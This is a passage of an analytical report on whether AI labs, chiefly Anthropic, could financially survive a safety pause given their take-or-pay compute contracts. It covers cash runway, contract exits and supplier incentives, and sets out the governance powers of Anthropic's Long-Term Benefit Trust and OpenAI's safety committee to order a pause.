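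The most rigid contracts are with the three big cloud companies, and all three are take-or-pay. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, a piece for a small newsletter, puts Anthropic's minimum payments under them at $276.2 billion in total. Sean also notes that the cloud companies collect this money only as they deliver the capacity, so a late data centre postpones part of the bill.

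The largest deals that reporters found in the prospectus are these.

| Supplier | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161 billion | Leases of several years |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |
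| Nscale (data centres) | $44.6 billion | To 2033 |
| Lambda (data centres) | $41.3 billion | To 2034 |

The prospectus also contains a standard table of contractual obligations, which totals only about $320.0 billion, of which $313.8 billion is purchase commitments. The table omits almost two-thirds of what Anthropic has signed. The National Law Review reports both this total and the larger one without reconciling them. The difference probably consists of leases that had not yet begun and contracts that Anthropic signed after the end of September.

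### The bill peaks before 2031

According to the 2 November figures, Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030. The difference, $377.7 billion, falls due over the 39 months from October 2027 to December 2030, or about $116 billion a year. The remaining $447.9 billion falls due from 2031 to 2045, or about $30 billion a year.

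These figures are averages. Payments will probably climb through 2028 and 2029 as suppliers hand over new data centres, so payments in the peak year could be well above $116 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reached a similar figure by a different method, estimating that the five largest deals alone would average $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything.

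Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion at a yearly rate. Its commitments for the next year are 1.8 times that. The same pause would cost Anthropic far more cash in 2029 than in 2027.

### What Anthropic earns and holds

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up 47% from the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

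Rijo gives the company's two main reasons for the loss. It rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and it took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months has almost no bearing on its ability to pay. About $94.3 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar instruments, which investors can exchange for shares. These became worth more as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss. In cash terms the business roughly breaks even. Lucas Wyland Walter, an entrepreneur quoted by Observer, calculated that 4% more revenue would have eliminated the nine-month operating loss.

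At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion, made up of $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and could draw on another $14.8 billion of credit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, observes that the company had raised about $141 billion and still had about $131 billion of it, so it has spent very little of its investors' money.

The share sale then nearly doubled the cash. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the sale had closed, bringing the company about $91.6 billion before fees. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately. All seven make chips or rent out computing, so some of that money will return to them as payment.

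Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can get out of its own commitments. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that at the end of June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn. Anthropic tells investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth to slow.

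### How long the money would last

Runway is how long a company can pay its bills from the cash it holds.

$$\text{runway} = \frac{\text{cash}}{\text{compute due} + \text{other cash costs} - \text{revenue}}$$

The denominator is the cash a lab uses up in a year. If revenue covers all costs, the denominator is zero or negative and the lab does not run out of cash.

The estimates below are original arithmetic from the reported figures, not Anthropic's forecasts. They rest on these assumptions:

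- The pause starts on 1 October 2026. Anthropic has $249 billion, which is its cash and investments at the end of September plus the proceeds of the share sale, less an allowance for fees.
- Anthropic pays $71 billion for compute in the first year and $116 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. It gets out of no contracts and rents no extra machines.
- Other cash costs are $23 billion a year. Operating costs in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, and removing compute and the donation charge leaves $5.7 billion, which is about $23 billion over a year.
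- Revenue before the pause is $68 billion a year, four times the third quarter's.
- Anthropic raises no new money, draws no credit and earns no interest.

If revenue halves to $34 billion, Anthropic pays $71 billion for compute and $23 billion for other costs in the first year. That is $60 billion more than it takes in, which leaves it with $189 billion. From the second year the compute bill is $116 billion, and the yearly shortfall grows to $105 billion. The $189 billion covers that for another 1.8 years, so Anthropic could keep paying for two years and ten months in total.

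| Case | Cash used in first year | Runway if compute stayed at $71 billion a year | Runway with rising payments | The same, without the share sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops, revenue stays flat | $26 billion | 9 years 7 months | 4 years 2 months | 2 years 6 months |
| Revenue halves | $60 billion | 4 years 2 months | 2 years 10 months | 1 year 8 months |
| All sales stop | $94 billion | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 1 month | 1 year 3 months |

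Rising payments shorten the runway most in the mildest case, where revenue stays flat. The first year uses only $26 billion of cash, and at that rate Anthropic could last nearly a decade. But each later year uses $71 billion, which cuts the runway by more than half. If all sales stop, the cash runs out so quickly that the later increase matters less.

Anthropic could afford a short pause in every case. Six months would use $13 billion with flat revenue, $30 billion with revenue halved and $47 billion with no sales. Even with no sales, it would have about $200 billion left. Six months without sales would also mean losing $34 billion of revenue and some customers permanently. But Anthropic could not truthfully say that such a pause would leave it unable to pay its suppliers.

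The flat-revenue case fits the early months of a training pause, before rivals release better models. In a longer pause, the lab's finances would probably move from the first row towards the second. The third row would apply only if Anthropic withdrew everything it sells, which goes well beyond the release pause it announced in November.

Some of the assumptions are too pessimistic. Interest of 4% on $249 billion would bring in about $10 billion in the first year. Other costs would also fall if sales did. Partners' fees and marketing took about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026, judging by Tom's Hardware's figures. If Anthropic stopped paying all of that when sales stopped, the shortest runway would grow by about three months. Leaving contracts would help more, if the contracts allow it.

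Other assumptions are too optimistic. No board would let the cash run down to zero before acting. If Anthropic's leaders wanted to keep enough cash to cover a year's bills, they would have to end the pause a year earlier than the table suggests, which would be after about 13 months if all sales had stopped. Investors would probably grow wary sooner than that.

These numbers depend heavily on revenue growth. Between late 2027 and 2030, Anthropic needs about $139 billion a year to cover compute and other costs, roughly twice its annualized third-quarter revenue. Two more quarters of 47% growth would be enough to reach that amount. But growth was 144% in the second quarter, so it is slowing fast, and a pause could well stop it.

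On the first day of trading, Amodei said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and release, and that its improved finances strengthen its resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (2026). The share sale did improve its finances, adding 20 months to the runway if revenue stays flat and 10 months if all sales stop, on the assumptions above. Each new compute contract Anthropic signs shortens that extra time.

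### Money that depends on growth

The runway estimates leave out another source of cash, financing from Anthropic's own suppliers. Forlini lists $42 billion of potential financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. A pause would affect each differently.

Google's funding for Anthropic is the most at risk in a pause, because Google can make $30 billion of it depend on revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Forlini's $20 billion may be what remains of this or a separate arrangement. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much growth it needs. A pause in sales could cause Anthropic to miss a target within months, and a training pause would do so later, once customers began to leave. If revenue had halved, the $30 billion would extend Anthropic's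 runway by about three months, but Google could then refuse to pay it.

Anthropic's access to Amazon's money depends mainly on what Amazon does. In April 2026 Amazon promised Anthropic $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more as the companies reached certain milestones, according to the investment blog InterCapital. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity and would expire in May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's listing. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that $15.0 billion of the facility was left at the end of July.

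A pause wouldn't stop this funding as long as Amazon kept delivering compute. But if Anthropic asked Amazon to slow deliveries to postpone some of the bill, that would also delay the funding, and after May 2029 Anthropic would lose whatever it had not drawn.

Broadcom's financing would continue during a pause but would cost more. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of the rent on its Broadcom equipment with notes instead of cash. Interest on the notes is normally 9% a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic misses the revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune report.

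If Anthropic paid $10 billion of rent this way, after three years it would owe $13.1 billion at the lower rate and $14.7 billion at the higher one. The discount on conversion could hurt existing shareholders more than the interest, because Broadcom would get more new shares if the share price fell, and a pause might well lower it. Still, a lab that is short of cash would rather defer the rent at 13% interest than pay it all now, so these notes could lengthen a pause.

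Broadcom also partly guarantees Anthropic's payments to others. In a $63 billion deal announced in October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will finance a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom must cover any gap between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and what the equipment sells for. If $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $13.75 billion. Broadcom's exposure could reach about $43 billion, so it has good reason to help Anthropic through a short pause and to be concerned about a long one.

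### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's position is harder to measure because it has filed its prospectus only confidentially, and because its signed contracts are easy to confuse with its spending plans. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that under its best-known contract, OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. The terms may have changed since then.

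The larger numbers are plans, which OpenAI can abandon during a pause, whereas it has to pay or negotiate its signed contracts. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute by 2030. In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, Stan (2026) reports that a July presentation puts compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, and warns that this figure may cover more kinds of spending than the first. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, is also a plan, and CNA reports that OpenAI expects to share its cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

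The July presentation does show how much OpenAI relies on growth. It forecasts that revenue will rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and that OpenAI will still spend $278 billion more than it takes in over those five years. Revenue would total about $760 billion over that period if it grew by the same percentage every year, but only $180 billion if it stayed at $36 billion. The $580 billion difference is about twice the shortfall that OpenAI already expects, so a long pause would force it to drop much of the plan.

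OpenAI's cash reserves are not public in the same detail, so estimating how long they would last would be guesswork. It needs regular new money because its planned shortfall averages about $56 billion a year. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $11 billion in November. That would cover about ten weeks of the shortfall.

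Google and Meta can pay for most of their computing from advertising profits. Both have also borrowed to build data centres, but neither needs next year's AI revenue to pay its suppliers. Google would gain something if Anthropic paused, because it would keep collecting Anthropic's minimum payments while Google's own models competed for Anthropic's customers. But Google also owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the sale price, and a long pause would probably reduce the value of that stake.

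Compute bills don't seem to be the only thing that weakens pause pledges. If they were, Google and Meta should have the firmest pledges. Google DeepMind's is among the firmer ones, but Meta, despite its large profits, dropped its promise to stop development when it rewrote its framework in April 2026.

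## Could a lab reduce its compute bill during a pause?

A lab that paused training could cancel very little of its compute bill in the first few months, but for about a year it could probably earn back much of the cost by selling its spare computing to customers. After that, it would need to end some contracts or persuade its suppliers to wait. This section again uses Anthropic as the example.

### Selling what training no longer needs

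Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, mostly on work that a training pause would interrupt. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, or 27%, and free access to Claude took at most $640 million. At least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic doesn't publish a finer breakdown. It says it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can presumably move machines from research to customers without asking its suppliers.

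Anthropic also says that customers want more computing than it can supply, so it should be able to sell more as soon as training paused. It could not sell everything it had been using for research, because safety work would continue and would probably grow, since the lab would need to fix whatever had made it pause. But if a pause freed even half of the $5.93 billion, Anthropic could more than double the computing that serves paying customers.

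By the previous section's estimates, Anthropic would use up about $26 billion of cash in the first year of a pause if its revenue stayed flat. Partners' fees and marketing take about 19 cents of each dollar of sales, so it would need about $32 billion of extra revenue to cover this. That would be a 47% increase over its current revenue, which grew by the same percentage in the third quarter alone.

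Anthropic would have enough machines to earn the extra $32 billion. In the first half of the year, it had $6.84 of revenue for each dollar it spent serving paying customers. At that rate, it would need less than $5 billion of computing, and half of what it would normally spend on training, research and internal use next year is more than $20 billion. It might have to cut prices to find enough buyers, but almost any sale would help, because it owes the money for the machines anyway.

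The compute bill becomes much harder to pay from the second year, when it rises to an average of $116 billion a year. If revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would be $71 billion short each year and would need about $88 billion in extra sales to cover the gap. It would have to more than double its present revenue with models over a year old, while competitors released new ones.

Mowshowitz thinks this kind of competition has already slowed Anthropic's growth. He attributes the slower third quarter mainly to a period when its models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others, although some people blame the time of year. Anthropic was still releasing new models at the time.

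Customers can also switch easily. Mint reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Amazon and Google also sell their own models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic is trying to steady its income by offering business customers discounts for signing multi-year contracts with minimum payments. A lab with many such contracts could afford a longer pause.

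None of this helps if the danger comes from models that customers already use. A lab worried about an unreleased model can keep selling its older ones. But if it found that users could get around the safeguards on everything it sells, selling more would spread the danger. If it stopped selling, the machines that serve customers would stand idle, as well as those it had used for training.

A lab with idle computers may also become less careful about whom it serves. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy. Turning such customers away would cost a lab more during a pause, because it would have no other use for the computing power.

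### Which contracts Anthropic can leave

Anthropic can leave most of its large contracts only if the supplier fails to meet its obligations, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the main terms.

| Supplier | What Anthropic owes | How the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A minimum, whatever it uses | Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | A minimum, whatever it uses | Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
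| Microsoft | A minimum, whatever it uses | Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it; Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| Broadcom | Rent on five-year equipment leases | Default |
| SpaceX's AI arm | About $3.1 billion a month once all capacity arrives | Either side gives 90 days' notice, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
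| Nscale | Payment for capacity delivered and accepted | Nscale misses delivery or availability targets, or commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion over the term | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure its building lease in time; otherwise Lambda must miss delivery dates or commit a serious breach |
| AMD | No fixed sum; expected to exceed $20 billion | AMD commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |

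A lab that falls short of its minimum with Google or Amazon has to pay the difference, which the industry calls a true-up. Sean calculates that the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums average about $34 billion a year over the life of the contracts.

Whether a lab could reduce its bill during a pause depends largely on how often the supplier checks for a shortfall. If it checks every year, a lab that pauses pays the top-up almost at once. If it checks only at the end of the contract, which for Amazon would be 2036, the lab could buy less during a pause and make up the difference later. Mint explains Amazon's top-up but not how often Amazon checks. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Google and Amazon top-ups come with "certain adjustments and exceptions", so labs may have more flexibility to cut spending than the main terms suggest.

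SpaceX is the only one of these suppliers that Anthropic can leave simply because it no longer wants the computing. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) estimates that the agreements could first end in late April and late June 2027, while Cape Fear Advisors puts both dates a few weeks earlier. Neither company was reported to have given notice by mid-November, so a pause that began in December 2026 would save nothing on the SpaceX agreements until at least April.

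After that, ending both agreements would save Anthropic about $37 billion a year at the present rate of $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic was due to pay $1.25 billion a month when Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described the arrangement in May. The saving could be almost a third of the average bill from late 2027, although it isn't clear how much of the SpaceX money Anthropic counts in its published totals.

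Anthropic may end these agreements even if it never pauses. Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop SpaceX first, because SpaceX's computing is expensive and Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. Infobae also reports an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts, which said the arrangement would end by mid-2027. If Anthropic was going to leave anyway, a pause would not make the exit more valuable.

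Giving the machines back has a drawback for safety too, because SpaceX could use them to train xAI's Grok. Anthropic would then be pausing while a competitor gained computing power. Demand is so high that Anthropic might also struggle to get the machines back when it wanted to resume.

Anthropic has $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on conditions or carry termination rights, but only $4.3 billion of that falls due before October 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Getting out of them would therefore barely reduce its bill in the first year. Many of the conditions also concern the supplier, so Anthropic can't trigger them at will.

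A pause might indirectly let Anthropic out of a compute contract. Lenders could refuse to finance a data centre for a lab that had stopped growing, and if the supplier then missed its deadline, Anthropic might be free to leave. Anthropic might also escape part of its Microsoft contract, because it can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered, presumably once the delivery date has passed. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others was arriving late.

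### Asking for more time

Suppliers generally charge for capacity as they deliver it, so a lab could also postpone some of its bill by taking delivery later. If every supplier agreed to delay by six months the capacity Anthropic is due to receive after September 2027, Anthropic's bill would stay at about $71 billion a year for those six months instead of rising to $116 billion. That would postpone about $22 billion, which Anthropic would still owe eventually.

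Large customers sometimes get suppliers to delay deliveries. IREN, which supplies AI computing to Microsoft, said in November 2026 that it had delayed some deliveries because Microsoft wanted changes to the network design. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity*, IREN moved capacity worth more than $4 billion in annual revenue from the end of the year to January, and possibly late February. A delay of a month or two would help little in a long pause, but a supplier may agree to one without much argument.

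The same report describes Microsoft turning off computing that it had rented from Oracle. Microsoft had declined to renew the contract rather than leaving it early. Anthropic could not do the same with Google and Microsoft until 2033, or with Amazon until 2036.

A company that wants a delay before its contract ends may be able to use a force majeure clause, which excuses or postpones its obligations when events outside its control prevent it from meeting them. Oracle used one in September 2026 at Project Jupiter, a data-centre campus in New Mexico that a subsidiary of the investment firm Blue Owl is building to support OpenAI. Reuters reports, citing a person familiar with the deal, that Oracle gave notice because of delays in securing power for the site, and that the project will be about a year late. Blue Owl has about $3 billion invested in the project and earns less on it until the building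 is finished, so it bears some of the cost of the delay.

Oracle got protection against a delay but is still bound by the deal. Blue Owl said the notice left everyone's financial commitments unchanged. In November, Oracle said it had all the money it needed to fulfil its contract with OpenAI and that its Abilene campus was nearly complete (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). A late site in New Mexico may postpone part of what OpenAI owes, but Oracle's other sites will keep supplying computing.

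A lab that paused voluntarily would have a much weaker case than Oracle, because it chose to pause under a policy that it wrote and can amend. It could argue that it never chose to build a dangerous model and only discovered the danger through testing. A supplier could reply that the lab had expected this kind of danger, since it had published a plan for it.

Nobody can run a data centre without electricity, but a paused lab still has working machines and the money to pay for them. It would probably lose a force majeure claim unless the contract listed safety pauses among the qualifying events. It would have a better argument if a government had ordered the pause.

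Even a successful claim could be expensive. Reuters found that Oracle's notice had unsettled lenders on other projects, including an Ohio campus that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI. If a lab claimed force majeure for a safety pause, lenders would have a new risk to worry about, and the lab might pay higher rents on its next contracts as a result.

### Reselling capacity or breaking the contract

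A lab that can't cancel its compute contracts might try to resell the capacity. It is unclear whether Anthropic's contracts allow this. Tom's Hardware describes how each contract can end but mentions no right to resell, and any resale terms in the deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom do not appear to be public.

Subletting is common elsewhere in the industry. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five sites where the cloud company Fluidstack rents data centres from their developers and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Those developers have evidently agreed to let Fluidstack pass the capacity on, but this doesn't show whether Anthropic could pass it on again.

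If Anthropic were allowed to resell its compute, it would find some chips much easier to resell than others. Exame's *Microsoft encerra gradualmente acordo de nuvem para IA com Oracle* (2026) reports Oracle's claim that customers renewed or took over older Nvidia-type capacity at prices 20% higher than before, although most of the chips were at least four years old. Oracle has an interest in saying so, and the figure covers only contracts that came up for renewal in one quarter. Still, it suggests that a lab with spare Nvidia machines would find customers for them.

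Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA says Google's own chips, called TPUs, are harder to lease to someone else because fewer users have systems designed for them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Anthropic rents TPUs under its Google and Broadcom contracts, which are among the hardest to leave.

Other AI developers are the most likely customers for a large block of AI chips. SpaceX already rents its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, even though Claude competes with Grok. A paused lab that did the same would be paying its bills by helping a competitor train the kind of model it had decided not to train itself. It could avoid this by selling more access to its older models, which is also a way of reselling compute and presumably needs no special permission.

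If several labs paused training together, each would worry less about falling behind. But they would all have spare machines at the same time, and fewer buyers would want them. Prices would probably fall, so each lab would recover less of its bill than if it paused alone.

Finally, a lab could stop paying and accept the legal consequences. In an ordinary contract, a supplier can usually claim only what it has lost. If a lab breaks a contract with $10 billion of rent remaining and the supplier rents the machines to someone else for $8 billion, the loss is $2 billion. In a compute shortage, the loss might be close to nothing. But a supplier with a take-or-pay contract may argue that the minimum payment is the agreed price and that the lab owes all of it, even if another customer rents the machines.

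Epoch AI describes another Broadcom lease, with a guarantee much like the one in the $63 billion deal, that shows what might happen next. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the equipment to be sold, and Broadcom then covers much of what the lenders are still owed. These terms are meant to protect lenders. Anthropic would lose the machines, and Broadcom would presumably try to recover its losses from Anthropic.

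Defaulting on its compute contracts is a poor way for a lab to fund a temporary pause, because any company that later rented it compute would want more money up front or a guarantee from somebody else.

### Would suppliers rather wait?

A supplier doesn't have to enforce its contract in full. If a paused lab is running out of money, the supplier can let the lab delay some payments in the hope that it recovers.

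Suppose a lab owes a supplier $12 billion a year for five years, but in the first year of a pause it can pay only $6 billion. If the supplier insists on the rest, the lab fails, and the supplier keeps the $6 billion and rents the machines to others for the remaining four years. If the supplier waits and the lab recovers, it eventually receives the full $60 billion. If it waits but the lab pays nothing in the second year and then fails, the supplier has only three years left to rent the machines out.

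| Rent available from others, per year | Supplier receives if it insists | If it waits and the lab fails | Chance of recovery that makes waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | $54 billion | $42 billion | 67% |
| $8 billion | $38 billion | $30 billion | 27% |
| $4 billion | $22 billion | $18 billion | 10% |

Suppliers will probably be least patient when computing is scarce, because they can then easily replace the lab as a customer. Suppliers of TPUs will probably be more patient than suppliers of Nvidia chips. The SpaceX contracts, which Anthropic can leave anyway, are therefore the least likely to produce a concession.

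Google and Amazon have another reason to wait because they both own shares in Anthropic. Mint reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion in the company since 2023. Google also guarantees part of the rent on data centres that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI says that at one of them, Lake Mariner, Google can pay missed rent and take over the lease if the tenant, Fluidstack, stops paying. If Anthropic failed and Fluidstack failed as a result, Google could lose a customer, much of its investment and the cost of the guarantee.

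But Google and Amazon are also Anthropic's rivals, and Anthropic warns investors that the incentives of its three big cloud suppliers "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Amazon also has some leverage. Zinner explains that it holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic and, when these fall due, can choose to recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

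Anthropic's suppliers have little reason to make concessions until its $249 billion runs low, which on the earlier estimates would take more than a year even if all sales stopped. A supplier could then refuse to postpone payments unless the lab said when it expected to start earning again. A lab that needed to postpone payments would have to let its suppliers influence how long the pause lasted.

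## Who can order a pause, and what would hold them back?

The boards of Anthropic and OpenAI can both legally order a pause, and shareholders would have little chance of getting a court to reverse it. Suppliers have no vote on either board, but the compute bill still matters because the directors would have to want a pause and the company would have to survive it. On the earlier estimates, Anthropic could survive a pause of a few months even with no sales, while OpenAI has a smaller financial margin.

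### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors may therefore treat harm to people outside the company as a reason to pause, even if shareholders would lose money. But the law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, so a board that released a risky model could also claim to have balanced them properly.

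Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form lets directors weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them answerable to the public. The Trust is meant to fill that gap. Its five trustees hold a special share that lets them elect directors and remove the ones they elected. The Trust is a "purpose trust", which is run to achieve an aim rather than to benefit named people, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

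The trustees can't order a pause themselves, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive either. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they chose, and the directors would then have to either tell Amodei to pause or dismiss him. The trustees get advance notice of some major board actions, but this may not help, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide on a release without the board. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval only in the close race described earlier.

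The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so four of them can decide, while holders of ordinary listed shares have the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Most of Anthropic's strategic business partners hold shares without votes. Investors could sell their shares in protest at a pause, but they couldn't vote the directors out.

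The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the special share disappears another 450 days later. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then split into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow any investor trying to replace the board.

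The Trust looks weaker against the founders than against investors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. Employees hold a different class of shares, which votes only on certain matters. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised a similar worry before the prospectus appeared, arguing that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown the Trust could act against their wishes. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees could impose a pause on unwilling founders only if enough employees sided with the trustees.

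So whether Anthropic pauses depends mostly on what its founders want. They have a financial reason to hesitate. Each planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the share sale and keep more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. If a pause halved the share price, each would lose about $9 billion on paper. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so most of that loss would fall on the charities. The seven founders also own only about 9% of the company, based on their shareholdings and the total implied by the $1.5 trillion valuation, including share options, in BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*. Other investors would bear more than nine-tenths of shareholders' losses from a pause, which should make it easier for the founders to order one.

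Beliefs may hold Anthropic's leaders back more than their shares do. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Leaders who believe this would be giving up the plan if they paused training for long, so they would hesitate even if Anthropic owed its suppliers nothing.

### OpenAI's safety committee

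A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business. The company took this form in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California had reviewed the plan and agreed not to object to it on certain conditions. The conditions that bear on a pause are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

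- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company, but he may attend all its board meetings.
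- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires directors to set aside shareholders' financial interests. This rule is much stricter than Anthropic's balancing duty. If OpenAI's directors released a model because they were worried about the share price, they would be violating the certificate.

OpenAI's directors could still consider the compute bill if they described it as a threat to the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. A director might sincerely believe that OpenAI is more careful than its competitors, and that a pause long enough to ruin it would leave the technology to less careful companies. The rule allows that argument because it is about the mission. Anthropic gives much the same reason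 for not pausing alone.

The Foundation also has money at stake. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners who opposed the restructuring, values its holding at close to $200 billion. The Foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could bias the committee towards speed.

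It's less clear that the committee could stop training. The agreements name halting a release as the strongest measure it can require. But the committee reviews how OpenAI develops models, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. That right might extend to training, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract or said what it counts as a safety and security issue.

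The Foundation's control is not permanent either. It lasts as long as the Foundation keeps its special shares, which its board can give up after 21 days' notice to California's attorney general. Nearly all of that board's members are also directors of the company. Other shareholders can remove company directors too, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any year. This would be difficult if the Foundation opposed it, because with the 26% stake it held in 2025, about nine in ten of the remaining votes would have to be for removal.

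OpenAI is subject to more outside enforcement than Anthropic. If OpenAI broke its agreement with California, the state could sue in San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general supervises it in this way.

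### Has OpenAI's committee used its power?

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter declined at the time to say whether his committee had ever held back a model, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for delays twice. He said it had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

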